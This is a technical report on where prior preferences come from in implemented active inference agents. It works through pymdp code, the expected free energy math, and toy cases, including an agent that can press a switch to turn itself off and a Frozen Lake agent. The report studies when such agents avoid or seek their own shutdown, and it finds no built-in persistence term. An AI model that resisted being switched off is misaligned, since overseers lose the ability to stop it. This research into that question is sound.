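# Where preferences come from in implemented active inference agents

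## What an active inference agent is and what a built-in drive to persist would be

Active inference is a framework from theoretical neuroscience that treats perception, learning and action as approximate Bayesian inference under one model of the world. Karl Friston and his collaborators developed it to explain how brains work, and most applications still model human and animal behaviour. Researchers have also used it to build artificial agents, from small programs that navigate a grid to neural networks that control simulated robots. Reinforcement learning, the better-known approach, trains agents on a reward signal that comes with the task. An active inference agent instead has prior preferences, a probability distribution over the outcomes it should encounter. It favours plans whose predicted outcomes match that distribution, but also gives some weight to what it would learn from each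 plan.

Active inference is based on the free-energy principle, according to which any system that maintains a boundary with its surroundings over time can be described as minimising a bound on the surprise of its sensory states. Whether a machine designed on this principle would try to stay in existence without being asked to depends largely on its prior preferences and where they come from. It is natural to expect that it would, because the principle is about things that stay in existence.

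### The loop and the model

*pymdp* (Heins, Millidge and colleagues, 2022) describes a Python library in which the agent's whole cycle takes four lines of code. The environment returns an observation. The agent updates its beliefs about the hidden state of the world, which it cannot observe directly. It then scores every available plan, or "policy" in the literature, which is a sequence of actions up to a fixed horizon. Finally, it picks an action from the better-scoring plans, the environment responds, and the cycle repeats.

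Both the inferring and the planning use the generative model, the agent's own probabilistic model of how hidden states change and produce observations. In pymdp it consists of four arrays:

- A holds the probability of each observation given each hidden state.
- B holds the probability of moving from each state to every other state under each action.
- C holds the prior preferences, as a score for each observation on a log-probability scale.
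- D holds the agent's beliefs about the state it starts in.

A, B and D are estimates of how the world is, so experience can correct them. C holds the agent's preferences and doesn't estimate anything, so an agent that never meets its preferred observation has no reason, within the model, to conclude that C was mistaken. Accordingly, the library's learning methods, as Heins and colleagues describe them, update A, B and D but not C. A user must supply A and B to create an agent but may leave out C. The library then fills C with a uniform distribution, which rates all outcomes equally.

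The generative process is the real or simulated environment outside the agent that produces its observations. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) defines it as a set of states, a set of observations, a set of actions, a final time step and two functions. One function gives the probabilities of each observation in each state, and the other gives the probabilities of the next state after each action. The agent's A and B approximate these functions and can be wrong. Even the short demonstration program published by Heins and colleagues contains a mismatch. In the last of its environment's three states, the environment returns one of three observations at random, each with probability one third, but the agent's A array puts those probabilities at about 0.27, 0.27 and 0.45. The program still runs because the library requires only that the environment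 accept the agent's actions and return observations of a type included in the model.

This distinction matters for a study of persistence because a programmer can end an agent's run with one line in the generative process, such as a rule that stops the run when the agent's energy reaches zero. The agent can plan around that rule only if its own model has a counterpart to it, usually an absorbing state in B, which no action leaves. An agent without a counterpart cannot predict its own end. If it still avoids danger, it must do so because of something else it predicts, such as an unpleasant observation just before the end.

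### Surprise and the two free energies

Surprise, in this literature, is a number: the negative log probability of an observation under a model, $-\ln p(o)$. An observation with probability 0.5 has a surprise of about 0.7, and one with probability 0.01 a surprise of about 4.6. To compute it exactly the agent would have to sum over every configuration of hidden states that might have produced the observation, which is impractical for all but small models. So the agent works with an upper bound. Write $q(s)$ for its current beliefs about the hidden states $s$. The variational free energy is then

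$$F = \mathbb{E}_{q(s)}\big[\ln q(s) - \ln p(o,s)\big] = D_{KL}\big[q(s)\,\|\,p(s|o)\big] - \ln p(o).$$

$D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, and is zero when the two are identical. $F$ therefore cannot fall below the surprise, and the agent closes the gap by moving its beliefs towards the exact Bayesian answer $p(s|o)$. If the agent also learns, it can lower $F$ further by adjusting A and B to fit what it has seen. It has no other way to lower $F$, because the observation has already arrived and C does not appear in the formula.

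Plans need another score, because the observations they lead to do not exist yet. Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2022), in *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action*, divide the work by time: agents minimise variational free energy with respect to past experience and expected free energy when they select future behaviour. For a plan $\pi$ and one future time step, a common form of expected free energy is

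$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{D_{KL}\big[Q(o|\pi)\,\|\,P_C(o)\big]}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(s|\pi)}\big[H[P(o|s)]\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}.$$

Here $Q(o|\pi)$ is the distribution of observations that the agent predicts from A and B if it follows the plan, and $P_C(o)$ is the distribution that C encodes. Risk is the divergence between the two. Ambiguity is the expected uncertainty about observations given the hidden states the plan leads to. The entropy $H$ measures this uncertainty by how spread out the distribution is. A plan that takes the agent into fog has high ambiguity, because in fog even a known location could look like many things. The agent adds up $G$ over the steps of a plan and assigns more probability to plans with lower totals.

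The same quantity has a second form, which shows more clearly what C does. By the definition of the divergence, risk equals $-\mathbb{E}_{Q(o|\pi)}[\ln P_C(o)] - H[Q(o|\pi)]$. Putting that into the formula gives

$$G(\pi) = -\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o|\pi)}\big[\ln P_C(o)\big]}_{\text{expected preference score}} - \underbrace{\Big(H[Q(o|\pi)] - \mathbb{E}_{Q(s|\pi)}\big[H[P(o|s)]\big]\Big)}_{\text{information gain}}.$$

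The bracket starts from the agent's total uncertainty about what it will observe and subtracts the part that would remain even if it knew the hidden state. The difference is how much the agent should learn about the hidden state from the observation, which some writers call epistemic value. The two forms agree as long as the agent's inference is accurate, which Heins and colleagues assume when pymdp computes $G$ in the second form. The library has a separate switch for each term, so an experimenter can turn off the preference score or the information gain and see the effect.

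In the first form C appears only in the risk, and in the second only in the expected preference score. Ambiguity and information gain depend on A, B and the agent's current beliefs. An agent that is still learning its arrays can have further terms, for the information a plan would yield about A and about B, and these do not contain C either. With flat preferences over $n$ observations, the preference score is $-\ln n$ for every plan, so information gain alone separates them. The risk does not vanish in that case; it becomes $\ln n - H[Q(o|\pi)]$, which is lower for plans with more varied outcomes. (Some agents, those of Torresan and colleagues among them, have preferences over hidden states instead of observations. The risk then compares distributions over states, and preferences still enter nowhere else.)

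### Why one might expect a drive to persist

In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) ask what things must do if they exist, whereas theories in biology often ask what things must do in order to exist. They answer that such a thing will behave as though it gathers evidence for its own model, and so for its own existence as the kind of thing the model describes, which they call self-evidencing. Mazzaglia and colleagues put the idea in terms of action, saying that agents act to counter the environmental forces that would keep them from a restricted set of preferred states. Heins and colleagues explain prior preferences with a model that assigns high probability to a body temperature of 37 degrees.

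One can argue that an active inference agent will work to persist because it minimises free energy, and living things persist by minimising free energy. For this conclusion to hold whatever preferences the designer puts in C, the agent's objective would need a persistence term, which is a part that favours the agent's continued operation independently of those preferences.

Neither form of $G$ has a term that rewards the agent for continuing to run. Its inputs are predicted observations, hidden states and model parameters, with no variable for whether the agent is still running. A longer life also doesn't earn a higher total merely by being longer. pymdp can enumerate all plans up to a common horizon, and it sums over the steps to that horizon whether or not the agent predicts that it will die on the way. If preferences are flat, steps before and after death get the same preference score.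 By contrast, a reinforcement learning task that gives one point for every step survived and ends the episode at death directly rewards staying alive.

A defender of the argument could answer that $G$ itself follows from the free-energy principle, so anything true of self-maintaining systems is also true of whatever minimises $G$. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) sets out the usual derivation and rejects it. According to that derivation, every state of an organism changes so as to minimise free energy, including the states that determine its plans. An organism that did not expect to minimise free energy in the future would choose plans that failed to do so, and would then not be a free-energy minimiser. The only consistent belief it can have about its plans is therefore that they will minimise free energy. Millidge and colleagues object that this does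 not settle what the "free energy" of a future observation is, and that $G$ is not the obvious candidate.

Millidge and colleagues construct a candidate they regard as more natural, the "free energy of the future". It keeps the terms of variational free energy but conditions them on a plan and averages over the observations the agent predicts. Like other free energies, it is an upper bound on surprise, in this case the expected surprise of future observations under the preferred distribution. But information gain has the opposite sign in it from the one it has in $G$, so an agent that minimised it would seek its preferred outcomes while learning as little as possible. Subtracting the information gain from the free energy of the future gives $G$, so on their account the curiosity in expected free energy is there by construction. Millidge and colleagues say that $G$ is still useful as an objective,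 but their objection undercuts the claim that a self-maintaining system has to plan by it.

The replacement that Millidge and colleagues propose is more favourable to the defender. It scores a plan by the divergence between the joint distribution over states and observations that the agent predicts and the one it desires. Once an observation is known, this measure reduces to variational free energy with a biased model, so one objective covers both perception and planning. Millidge and colleagues think one could argue that the principle mandates it. Even so, the desired distribution is an input to the calculation, as it is for the other two objectives.

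The free-energy principle offers an account of where a living organism's preference distribution comes from. Friston and colleagues consider systems that keep returning to a set of characteristic states, and the long-run probabilities of those states serve as the generative model. The organism "prefers" what it typically does, and it has to be alive to do anything, so preference and survival go together. Nothing ties them together when an engineer types numbers into C. The engineer can give the highest score to an observation that arrives only when the agent is destroyed, and the equations will still work. Friston and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They write that simulations rest on specifying a generative model, and that committing to a specific model means committing to a specific theory, which can turn out to be false even though the principle cannot.

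People who build these agents tend to say this openly. Torresan and colleagues state that goal-directedness does not follow from free-energy minimisation alone, and that designers generally have to specify the preferences in advance, which amounts to designing a reward function. Mazzaglia and colleagues call the choice of a correct set of preferences for artificial agents "problematic". A small experiment by Torresan and colleagues shows how much the choice matters. They put four groups of ten agents in a three-by-three grid, with the bottom right corner as the goal, and gave each group a different preference distribution. One group's distribution put nearly all the probability on a specific target square at each time step. From the eighth of 200 episodes onwards, every agent in that group reached the corner every time. Agents that had only the final square as their target learned more slowly,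 and their success rate fell sharply at around episode 50 before it recovered.

This account needs qualifying for the older, continuous-time versions of active inference, in which actions reduce variational free energy directly by changing what the agent senses, and there is no separate score for plans. Millidge and colleagues caution that their conclusions may differ for these versions. An agent of this type still acts to make its own predictions come true, however, so the source of those predictions still needs to be explained.

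### Five possible sources of self-preservation

Some active inference agents avoid death, or at least last longer than agents that act at random. If no persistence term explains this, five other things might. They can occur together in one agent, but they differ in what would make the behaviour stop.

The most direct form of a built-in drive to persist is an explicit preference for survival. The designer gives a high score in C to observations that mean the agent is alive or in good condition, such as a body temperature of 37 degrees, and the agent plans to keep receiving them. If the experimenter makes C flat, this preference disappears.

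C may instead favour something that death would put out of reach, such as food or a goal square. Persistence is then instrumental. It requires more than an explicit preference does, because B has to represent death and the planning horizon has to be long enough for the loss to affect the score. It also depends on what the agent would observe after death. If the absorbing state produced the preferred observation forever, an agent with the same C would seek that state.

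Curiosity is the one source that remains in $G$ when C is flat. In an absorbing state that the agent already understands, every further observation is predictable and the information gain is zero, whereas a live agent may still have something to learn. This difference can be enough to keep the agent away from death. Information gain is the term in $G$ closest to a drive to persist, but it is unreliable. It fades as the agent runs out of things to learn, and it can also lead the agent into a fatal state it has never entered, because going in may be the most informative plan available.

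Curiosity and preference are not always easy to separate. In *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024), the agent has a "wandering phase" in which its preference distribution is its own world model, averaged over the actions it might take. Substituting this distribution into expected free energy still leaves an information-gain term. Torresan and colleagues found a similar effect in the risk term. Their agents made only vague predictions about plans they had rarely tried, and a vague prediction is closer to a sharply peaked preference than a confident prediction of the wrong square is. Untried plans that could not reach the goal therefore had low risk, which made the agents more inclined to try them. By the same reasoning, a fatal plan could look attractive to an agent that had never tried it.

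Avoiding surprise can also look like self-preservation in environments where failure brings disorder. Some agents have no C. They fit a model to their own experience and act so that their observations stay probable under it. If mistakes lead to a stream of unfamiliar observations, such an agent will learn to avoid them, and from outside it will seem to value its life. It survives because its objective suits the environment. If death led to a blank, unchanging screen instead, the same objective could favour dying.

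The last possibility is that nothing in the system works towards persistence and the free-energy account is only a description. Anyone who studies things that have lasted is looking at a selected sample, because the things that fell apart are no longer there to study. Friston and colleagues call the free-energy principle a general description of "things" defined in a particular way. They liken it to Hamilton's principle of least action, which describes the path of a thrown ball but not how to throw one. Such a description can fit a cloud of simulated particles as well as a cell, and it gives no reason to expect a newly built machine to last.

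## Preferences written by hand in pymdp

In pymdp, the prior preferences are a short array of numbers in a program, called C, so it is easy to find out who supplied them. In the library's tutorials, the programmer supplies them. One can also change one number in C and nothing else, then calculate what happens to an agent that can switch itself off.

The pymdp library has changed since Heins and colleagues described it in 2022, but its learning method still does not update C, according to the current reference pages. Pymdp's *Release Notes* describe version 1.0.0 as the first major release since the 0.0.7 line. Its developers rebuilt the library around JAX, a Python package for fast numerical computing, and moved the older NumPy-based code to a module called pymdp.legacy. In June 2026 ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed 1.0.3 as the latest release.

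### Building an agent

A designer chooses the number of observations, hidden states and actions in the model, then creates arrays of matching size and fills them in. pymdp can generate random A and B arrays for demonstrations, but in *pymdp Fundamentals* Heins expects most users to start with zeros or uniform values and enter the probabilities "by hand" to suit their task. The current version of pymdp can create the arrays from a written description of the states and actions, but they start as zeros and the designer still has to enter the values.

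If the agent receives several kinds of observation at once, such as its location and whether it has won something, each kind (a "modality") has a C of its own. The log scores in C are relative, and a softmax function turns them into the preference distribution:

$$P_C(o) = \frac{e^{C(o)}}{\sum_{o'} e^{C(o')}}.$$

Only the differences between entries matter. Adding 5 to every entry leaves $P_C$ unchanged, and raising one entry by 1 makes that observation about 2.7 times as probable relative to the others. These differences are in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. Expected free energy is also in nats, so one can compare a score in C directly with an amount of information.

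The older code of pymdp includes a ready-made model of a gambling task. The agent can play a machine whose payout state it cannot see, or first consult a hint that is right 80 percent of the time. The program sets all of C to zero, then gives 1.0 to an observation called REWARD and −1.0 to one called PUN, for punishment. According to a comment in the code, the REWARD line is there to "make the observation we've a priori named `REWARD` actually desirable". The name alone has no effect on the agent. After the softmax, REWARD has a preferred probability of 0.67, PUN 0.09 and the neutral outcome 0.24. The scores for the hint and the agent's location stay at zero, so the agent has no preference about them, though it may still consult the hint for information.

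A designer can also leave C out and get the uniform preferences mentioned earlier. C defaults to None in pymdp's *Agent class*, the reference page for the older version, and the *NumPy/legacy to JAX Migration* guide builds working agents from A and B alone in both versions. pymdp's examples write flat preferences as either zeros or equal probabilities, and the softmax makes these identical. *Quickstart (JAX)*, the first program a new user is likely to run, also gives its agent "a flat C vector". A designer who enters no preferences therefore gets an agent that has none, including any for continuing to run. If one of the agent's observations means that it is off, that observation gets the same score as all the others.

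C enters the scoring of plans through the expected preference score. pymdp reports the negative of the expected free energy $G$, which the current version calls neg_efe, so in its output higher numbers are better. The probability of each plan follows from

$$Q(\pi) = \text{softmax}\big(-\gamma\, G(\pi) + \ln E(\pi)\big).$$

The precision $\gamma$ controls how strongly small differences in $G$ affect the choice. Its default in the older version is 16. $E$ is a prior distribution over plans and can represent a habit. By default, the older version also looks only one step ahead and picks the most probable action instead of drawing one at random.

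E is separate from C, so a designer could make an agent avoid its off switch by giving low prior probability to plans that use the switch, even if the agent has no preference about being off. Another input, H, lists goal states for a method called inductive planning. In an example program in the pymdp repository, the designer marks the bottom corner of a seven-by-seven grid as the goal in both C and H, and turns off information gain. The agent's plans are one step long, yet it walks from the middle of the grid to the corner in six moves, because inductive planning can account for goals up to seven steps away. An experimenter who wants to remove an agent's preferences therefore has to check E and H as well as C, all of which are optional inputs from the designer.

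### The line where the goal enters

In *Tutorial 1*, Heins builds an agent without the library's ready-made agent class, so all the steps are visible. The world is a three-by-three grid, with coordinates from (0,0) in the top left corner to (2,2) in the bottom right. The agent always sees which square it is on, so A is a nine-by-nine identity matrix. B describes the five actions up, down, left, right and stay. A move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. D puts all the probability on the starting square. These three arrays describe the grid correctly but don't specify where the agent should go.

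The goal enters in one place. The program creates C as nine zeros, sets the desired location to (2,2), looks up the index of that square, and executes

`C[desired_location_index] = 1.0`

The tutorial treats C as probabilities instead of log scores, so this line means the agent expects with certainty to be on the bottom right square. Heins later changes the preferred square to (1,2) for a demonstration, then changes it back. The agent's behaviour follows the new coordinates each time, although A and B stay the same.

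The demonstration puts the agent in the centre square and compares two moves. Moving right takes it to the preferred square and has an expected free energy of 0. Moving left has an expected free energy of 36.84, which is $-\ln(10^{-16})$, because the program uses $10^{-16}$ in place of zero when it takes logarithms. The probability of moving left is then about $10^{-16}$.

The library's own agent class interprets C as log scores, so copying the tutorial's vector into it would make the goal only 1 nat better than any other square, instead of 36.84. The goal's preferred probability would be about 0.25, against 0.09 for each of the others. With a precision of 16, the agent would usually still head for the goal, but expected information gain could outweigh the preference far more easily.

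With the goal at (2,2) and a start on the square above it, the agent arrives after one move and stays there until the run ends. From the top left corner, it fails to reach the goal and moves back and forth between (0,0) and (0,1). It looks only one step ahead, and no single move reaches the goal, so all five actions have the same score. Heins then lets it compare sequences of actions. The goal is four moves from the corner, and there are 625 possible four-step plans, but the run in the tutorial uses three-step plans. Because none of these reaches the goal from the corner, the agent does not leave the corner on its first move. It then happens to step to (0,1), which is three moves from the goal, and takes a direct route from there.

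Replacing the goal line with a uniform C gives every action from every square the same score, $\ln 9 = 2.197$, because the agent can predict each result exactly and has nothing to learn. The agent then moves at random, since nothing in the program except the designer's goal line favors one action over another.

The tutorial agent cannot die. Its run stops when a loop counter reaches 5 or 10, and none of its arrays represents the counter. If a programmer added a rule that permanently ended the run when the agent reached (2,2), the agent would still walk there.

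### An agent that can switch itself off

We can see how C affects persistence only if the model includes a state that the agent cannot leave. The following example is this report's own and does not come from pymdp's documentation.

The agent can observe cue 1, cue 2 or "off". It can enter a room, which always displays the same cue, or press a switch. The switch leads to an absorbing state, in which the agent observes "off" at every step from then on. Every hidden state produces one observation with certainty, so ambiguity is zero and the expected free energy equals the risk.

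Suppose C is flat, so that each observation has a preferred probability of one third, and the agent does not yet know which cue the room displays. It gives each cue a probability of one half. For a single step,

$$G(\text{room}) = 2\cdot\tfrac12\ln\frac{1/2}{1/3} = \ln 3 - \ln 2 = 0.405, \qquad G(\text{off}) = \ln\frac{1}{1/3} = \ln 3 = 1.099.$$

Lower is better, so the agent enters the room. The difference is $\ln 2 = 0.693$, the information it expects to gain from finding out which of two equally likely cues is there. With a precision of 16 and no habits in $E$, the plan to enter the room is $2^{16}$, or 65,536, times as probable as the plan to press the switch. Someone who saw only this step might well conclude that the agent has a strong drive to stay on.

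Once the agent has seen the cue, it can predict what the room will display, so the score for the room rises to $\ln 3 = 1.099$. This equals the score for "off", so the agent is indifferent between the two. That is dangerous because switching off is irreversible. If the agent chooses between the room and the switch by coin toss at every step, the chance that it is still on after ten steps is about one in a thousand.

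The designer now changes the score of "off" and leaves both cues at zero. The table gives $G$ for one step under three settings.

| Score of "off" in C | Room, cue unknown | Room, cue known | "Off" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.405 | 1.099 | 1.099 |
| −4 | 0.009 | 0.702 | 4.702 |
| +4 | 3.343 | 4.036 | 0.036 |

With a score of −4 on "off", the agent that knows the cue avoids "off" by 4 nats, which is an explicit preference for survival. With a score of +4 and the rest of the model unchanged, it seeks "off" by the same margin. If the cue is unknown, curiosity adds 0.693 nats in favour of the room in both cases. Any score on "off" above 0.693 outweighs this curiosity, and the agent switches itself off before looking into the room.

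A designer who includes "off" among the observations must choose a score for it. Even a score of zero is a preference, because it makes "off" as good as either cue. Specifying in B that the state is permanent does not make the state any worse, since the score depends on what the agent would observe there.

### Staying on for the sake of something else

An agent can also avoid "off" when C does not give that observation a negative score. Suppose the designer gives cue 1 a score of +2 and leaves cue 2 and "off" at zero. If the agent predicts an observation with certainty, the penalty for one step is 0.240 nats for cue 1 and 2.240 nats for cue 2 or "off". An agent that knows the room displays cue 1 therefore prefers staying to switching off by 2 nats. If it knows the room displays cue 2, it is indifferent between the two. Its persistence is instrumental because it avoids being off only when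 that would prevent it from observing cue 1.

A general formula covers all these cases. Compare a plan $\pi$ of $H$ steps with the plan of switching off at once. Write $I_t$ for the information gain at step $t$ of plan $\pi$. The normalising constant from the softmax appears equally often in both totals and cancels, which leaves

$$G(\text{off}) - G(\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{H}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{Q(o_t|\pi)}\big[C(o_t)\big] + I_t - C(\text{off})\Big).$$

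If the sum is positive, the agent prefers $\pi$ to switching off. A low $C(\text{off})$ makes the sum positive through an explicit preference for survival. High scores for other observations make it positive instrumentally, since staying on lets the agent reach them. The information gain $I_t$ is curiosity's contribution. When $C$ is flat and there is nothing to learn, the sum is zero for a plan of any length, because it has no persistence term.

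The sum stops at $H$, so instrumental persistence depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose that cue 1 is at the end of a corridor, and the agent knows it will see cue 2 after one step and cue 1 after two. With one-step plans, walking on and switching off both score 2.240. The agent is indifferent to being switched off, even though it has a clear preference that being off would frustrate. With two-step plans, walking on scores $2.240 + 0.240 = 2.479$, after rounding, and switching off scores $2 \times 2.240 = 4.479$. Walking on is now better by 2 nats, so the agent avoids the switch. Only the planning horizon has changed, and its default in the older version of pymdp is one step. The same limitation left the tutorial agent wandering in its corner.

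The cancellation in the formula works because both plans have the same number of steps, with the absorbing state filling the steps after death. Stopping the sum at death would give a different result. Risk and ambiguity are never negative, so each further step in this form of $G$ either raises the total or leaves it unchanged. With flat preferences and a known cue, $G$ is 2.197 for two steps in the room, but would be 1.099 for a plan that ended after one step in "off". The agent would prefer to die early because that plan had fewer steps to add up. A check for a drive to persist in an active inference agent should therefore cover how the program scores the steps after death as well as C.

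### The same goal written four ways

In the "off" example, every outcome was either known or had known odds. When agents have to learn what their actions do, the way a designer writes a goal can affect which mistakes the agents make. Torresan and colleagues studied this in the grid experiment described earlier, where the agents had to reach the bottom right corner. The agents knew A but had to learn B.

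The four kinds of agent differed in two aspects of the preference distribution. A hard preference put nearly all the probability on one square, while a soft preference spread it over the grid according to each square's distance from the goal, counted in horizontal and vertical moves. Agents also either had intermediate goals, with a separate preference distribution for each time step marking out a route, or used one distribution throughout. An episode lasted five steps, and each agent compared 256 four-move plans. Only six of these reach the corner, one for each possible order of two moves down and two to the right.

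The agents with hard intermediate goals soon succeeded every time. Those with soft intermediate goals took longer, and their success rate fell below 100 percent in several episodes after the main learning phase ended at about episode 17. Both kinds of agent without intermediate goals had the setback around episode 50 described earlier. They recovered quickly, and in most later episodes at least 60 percent of them reached the corner.

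The agents without intermediate goals were on the final square 15 percent of the time with soft preferences and 14.2 percent with hard ones. If these figures are shares of time steps, the highest possible is 20 percent, not 100, because even a perfect agent reaches the square only at the last of the five steps. With only ten agents in each group, the small gap between them is weak evidence of a real difference.

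Torresan and colleagues examined the scores of individual plans to explain the failures. Their agents keep no record of their own past actions, so each plan receives two scores: a variational free energy, which measures how well it explains the observations so far, and an expected free energy, which measures how well it should turn out. Without intermediate goals, the two scores often conflicted. Some plans that could not reach the corner had a high variational free energy, which made them less probable, but their expected free energy was so low that they were still more probable overall than some of the plans that worked.

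The low scores came from the risk term, which favoured vague predictions about unfamiliar plans. In an example with invented numbers, a hard preference puts 0.92 on the goal and 0.01 on each of the other eight squares. A plan that the agent confidently expects to end on a wrong square then has a risk of $-\ln 0.01 = 4.61$, while a plan that it thinks equally likely to end on any of the nine squares has a risk of only 1.91. The second risk is lower, even though eight ninths of the predicted probability is on wrong squares, because the risk formula subtracts the prediction's entropy, which is 2.197 for nine equally likely squares.

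The agents often reached the goal despite this, because they considered all the plans instead of following only the most probable one. For each possible action, they added up the probabilities of the plans that had it as the next move, and took the action with the highest total. The successful plans all consist of moves down and to the right, so their combined probability could exceed that of a single bad plan that ranked above each of them. In two individual agents without intermediate goals, the probability of wrong moves rose and fell in cycles, and in some episodes a wrong move was slightly more probable than any other.

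The same effect can outweigh an explicit preference for survival written into C. Suppose the agent from the "off" example is in a room whose cue it knows, and its designer has given "off" a score of −3. It comes across an unfamiliar switch and predicts that pressing it is equally likely to lead to cue 1, cue 2 or "off". The one-in-three chance of "off" subtracts 1 nat from the value of pressing the switch, but the entropy of the prediction adds $\ln 3 = 1.099$ nats, so the agent presses it. To prevent this, the designer would have to set the score for "off" below −3.296.

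Torresan and colleagues think that specifying preferences amounts to designing a reward, and their results fit this view well. The most successful agents were those whose designers wrote the most of the solution into the preferences, down to the square for each time step, but these agents learned less about how the grid worked. Agents that had only the final goal made more mistakes but found all six routes, and Torresan and colleagues suggest that they might cope better if something blocked one.

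Preferences are also mathematically close to reward. Active inference leaves out the reward included in standard definitions of this kind of decision problem, but Torresan and colleagues note that one can restore it by treating it as part of the observation. If the designer switches off information gain, pymdp ranks plans by the expected total of C, exactly as a reward maximiser with C as its reward would. With information gain switched on, doubling C can change what the agent does, whereas doubling all rewards doesn't change a reward maximiser's ranking of plans. In the "off" example with an unknown cue, information gain outweighs a score of +0.5 on "off" but not a score of +1. The designer therefore has to choose the overall size of the preferences as well as their order.

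Torresan and colleagues acknowledge that the designer doesn't always have to supply preferences, since some active inference agents can learn theirs. None of the four kinds of agent in their experiment learned their preferences. The grid also had no fatal squares, so the results concern the source of goal-directed behaviour and only indirectly the source of persistence.

### Which preferences fit the agent's senses

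The tutorial's scoring function takes A and C as separate inputs and does not check one against the other, so the designer can put any numbers in C. Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024) found in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* that the theory is less permissive. They asked whether four common formulas for expected free energy all follow from a single definition. The formulas are risk over observations plus ambiguity, risk over hidden states plus ambiguity, information gain combined with a preference score, and a version built from an entropy and an expected energy.

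Champion and colleagues found one definition that yields all four formulas, but it only allows an agent a limited class of preferences over observations, those compatible with the likelihood (the A array in pymdp). They note that nobody has justified this definition. Another definition has been justified, but it yields only the formula with risk over states and the one with entropy and energy.

The restriction arises because preferences over observations and preferences over hidden states have to belong to the same model. If $P_C(s)$ is the preferred distribution over states, then

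$$P_C(o) = \sum_s P(o|s)\,P_C(s),$$

so the preferred observations must be a mixture of the columns of A. Heins's tutorial happens to contain a good illustration. In one variant of its A array the top left square is "blurry": an agent standing there sees that square, the one to the right or the one below, each with probability one third. No other square ever looks like the top left one. The agent could therefore want to be on the top left square with certainty, but a preference for seeing it with a probability above one third would be incompatible with its senses. The program would still run with such a C. However, the formula that scores observations and the formula that scores states would no longer be two versions of the same quantity.

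This restriction does not rule out preferences for self-destruction. Suppose the room in the "off" example displays its cue unreliably, so that the agent sees the right cue 80 percent of the time and the other one 20 percent. A compatible C can then make cue 1 at most four times as probable as cue 2, a difference of 1.386 nats. This limit rules out the score of +2 on cue 1, which kept the agent from switching itself off. A score of +4 on "off" is still compatible with A, because the "off" state produces its observation with certainty.

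## The Frozen Lake agent with its preferences removed, then learned

In the "off" example, one number in C determined whether the agent switched itself off. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, made a similar change to a simulated agent. They put an agent with strong preferences and a copy without any into a small world with a hole in it, and recorded how often each reached the goal. They then let agents that started without preferences learn them from experience, and some learned to seek the hole.

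### The lake

The world is a reduced version of FrozenLake, a standard test for reinforcement learning agents from the OpenAI Gym collection. It is a three-by-three grid, numbered from 1 in the top left corner to 9 in the bottom right. The agent starts on square 1. A Frisbee lies on square 6 and a hole on square 8, or the other way round, each three moves from the start. An episode ends when the agent reaches either square, or after 15 moves. The agent scores 100 if it gets the Frisbee and 0 if it doesn't, so its average score is the percentage of episodes in which it succeeded.

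The agent has an accurate model of how its moves work, in which squares 6 and 8 are both absorbing states. At first it doesn't know which of them has the hole. It can only find out by moving onto one of them, because it observes a positive or negative score on those two squares and a neutral score everywhere else. It carries what it learns in one episode into the next.

The agent's preferences are +4 nats for a positive score and −4 for a negative one, so it expects to find the Frisbee about 3,000 times ($e^8$) as often as it expects to fall into the hole. The copy, which Sajid and colleagues call the null model, has the same model of the lake but a preference of zero for every outcome.

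Frozen Lake is an imperfect test of persistence because reaching the Frisbee ends the episode, just as falling into the hole does. An agent with a persistence term would avoid both squares and keep walking until its 15 moves ran out. Falling into the hole is also a mild kind of death, since the agent starts the next episode with its memory intact.

### What the agent did without preferences

Sajid and colleagues ran 200 trials of 500 episodes for each agent. With the hole in a fixed place, the agent with preferences scored 99.88 on average and the null agent 50.03. When they swapped the hole and the Frisbee at episodes 21, 121, 141, 251 and 451, the agent with preferences scored 98.90 and the null agent 50.22.

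The points that the first agent lost are about what it costs to find the hole. In the first episode it has to guess between two squares, and it should be wrong half the time. Over 500 episodes this costs 0.1 points on average, for an expected score of 99.90. Each swap costs one more episode, because the agent goes to where the Frisbee used to be, falls in, and infers that the two have changed places. With five swaps the expected score is 98.90, the same as the published figure. (The quick recovery owes something to the designers, who built both layouts into the agent's model.)

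This agent guesses even though it rates the hole very badly. If a neutral score counts as zero, an even chance of +4 or −4 is worth the same as staying on the ice. Guessing also provides $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats of information about the layout, so the agent prefers to guess.

The null agent falls into the hole about half the time because it has no preference between the hole and the Frisbee, and the two squares are equally informative. Finding either one reveals where the other is. Staying on the ice would teach the agent nothing about the layout, so its curiosity leads it to one of these two squares, both of which end the episode.

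This explanation fits the first episode better than the other 499. Once the null agent has visited either square in the fixed lake, it knows the layout and has little left to learn. Sajid and colleagues expect its behaviour to become purposeless over time. A purposeless agent that chooses among the four moves at random would reach square 6 or 8 within 15 moves in about 79 percent of episodes, and so score about 39. A null agent that scores 50, and falls into the hole equally often, reaches one of the two squares almost every time.

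In a further set of runs, with 100 agents and 100 episodes each, the active inference agent with flat preferences scored 44.00. Sajid and colleagues do not explain why it scored 50 in one experiment and 44 in the other, but both scores are above the random score. Its episodes lasted 8.67 moves on average, slightly fewer than the 9.20 expected from random moves, so the agent showed no tendency to prolong them when it had no preferences.

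Two reinforcement learning agents were compared with the active inference agent. The first was a Bayesian agent, which keeps probabilities for where the reward might be. Without any reward, it scored 39.94 and took 9.17 moves. Sajid and colleagues suggest that both this agent and the active inference agent were exploring to improve their models, but the Bayesian agent's figures are almost exactly those of random moves. The second agent used Q-learning, a simpler method that learns the value of each action from reward. With no reward to learn from, it walked in a circle for all 15 moves, so it lasted longest of the three, although it had no preference for doing so.

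### Which preference keeps the agent out of the hole

In the same runs, Sajid and colleagues varied the rewards for the Frisbee, the hole and ordinary ice, and converted those rewards into preferences. The table gives the results for the active inference agent.

| Frisbee | Hole | Ordinary ice | Average score | Average moves |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 44.00 | 8.67 |
| 0 | −100 | 0 | 0.00 | 15.00 |
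| 100 | 0 | 0 | 99.50 | 3.07 |
| 100 | −100 | 0 | 99.52 | 3.03 |
| 100 | 0 | −10 | 99.47 | 3.00 |
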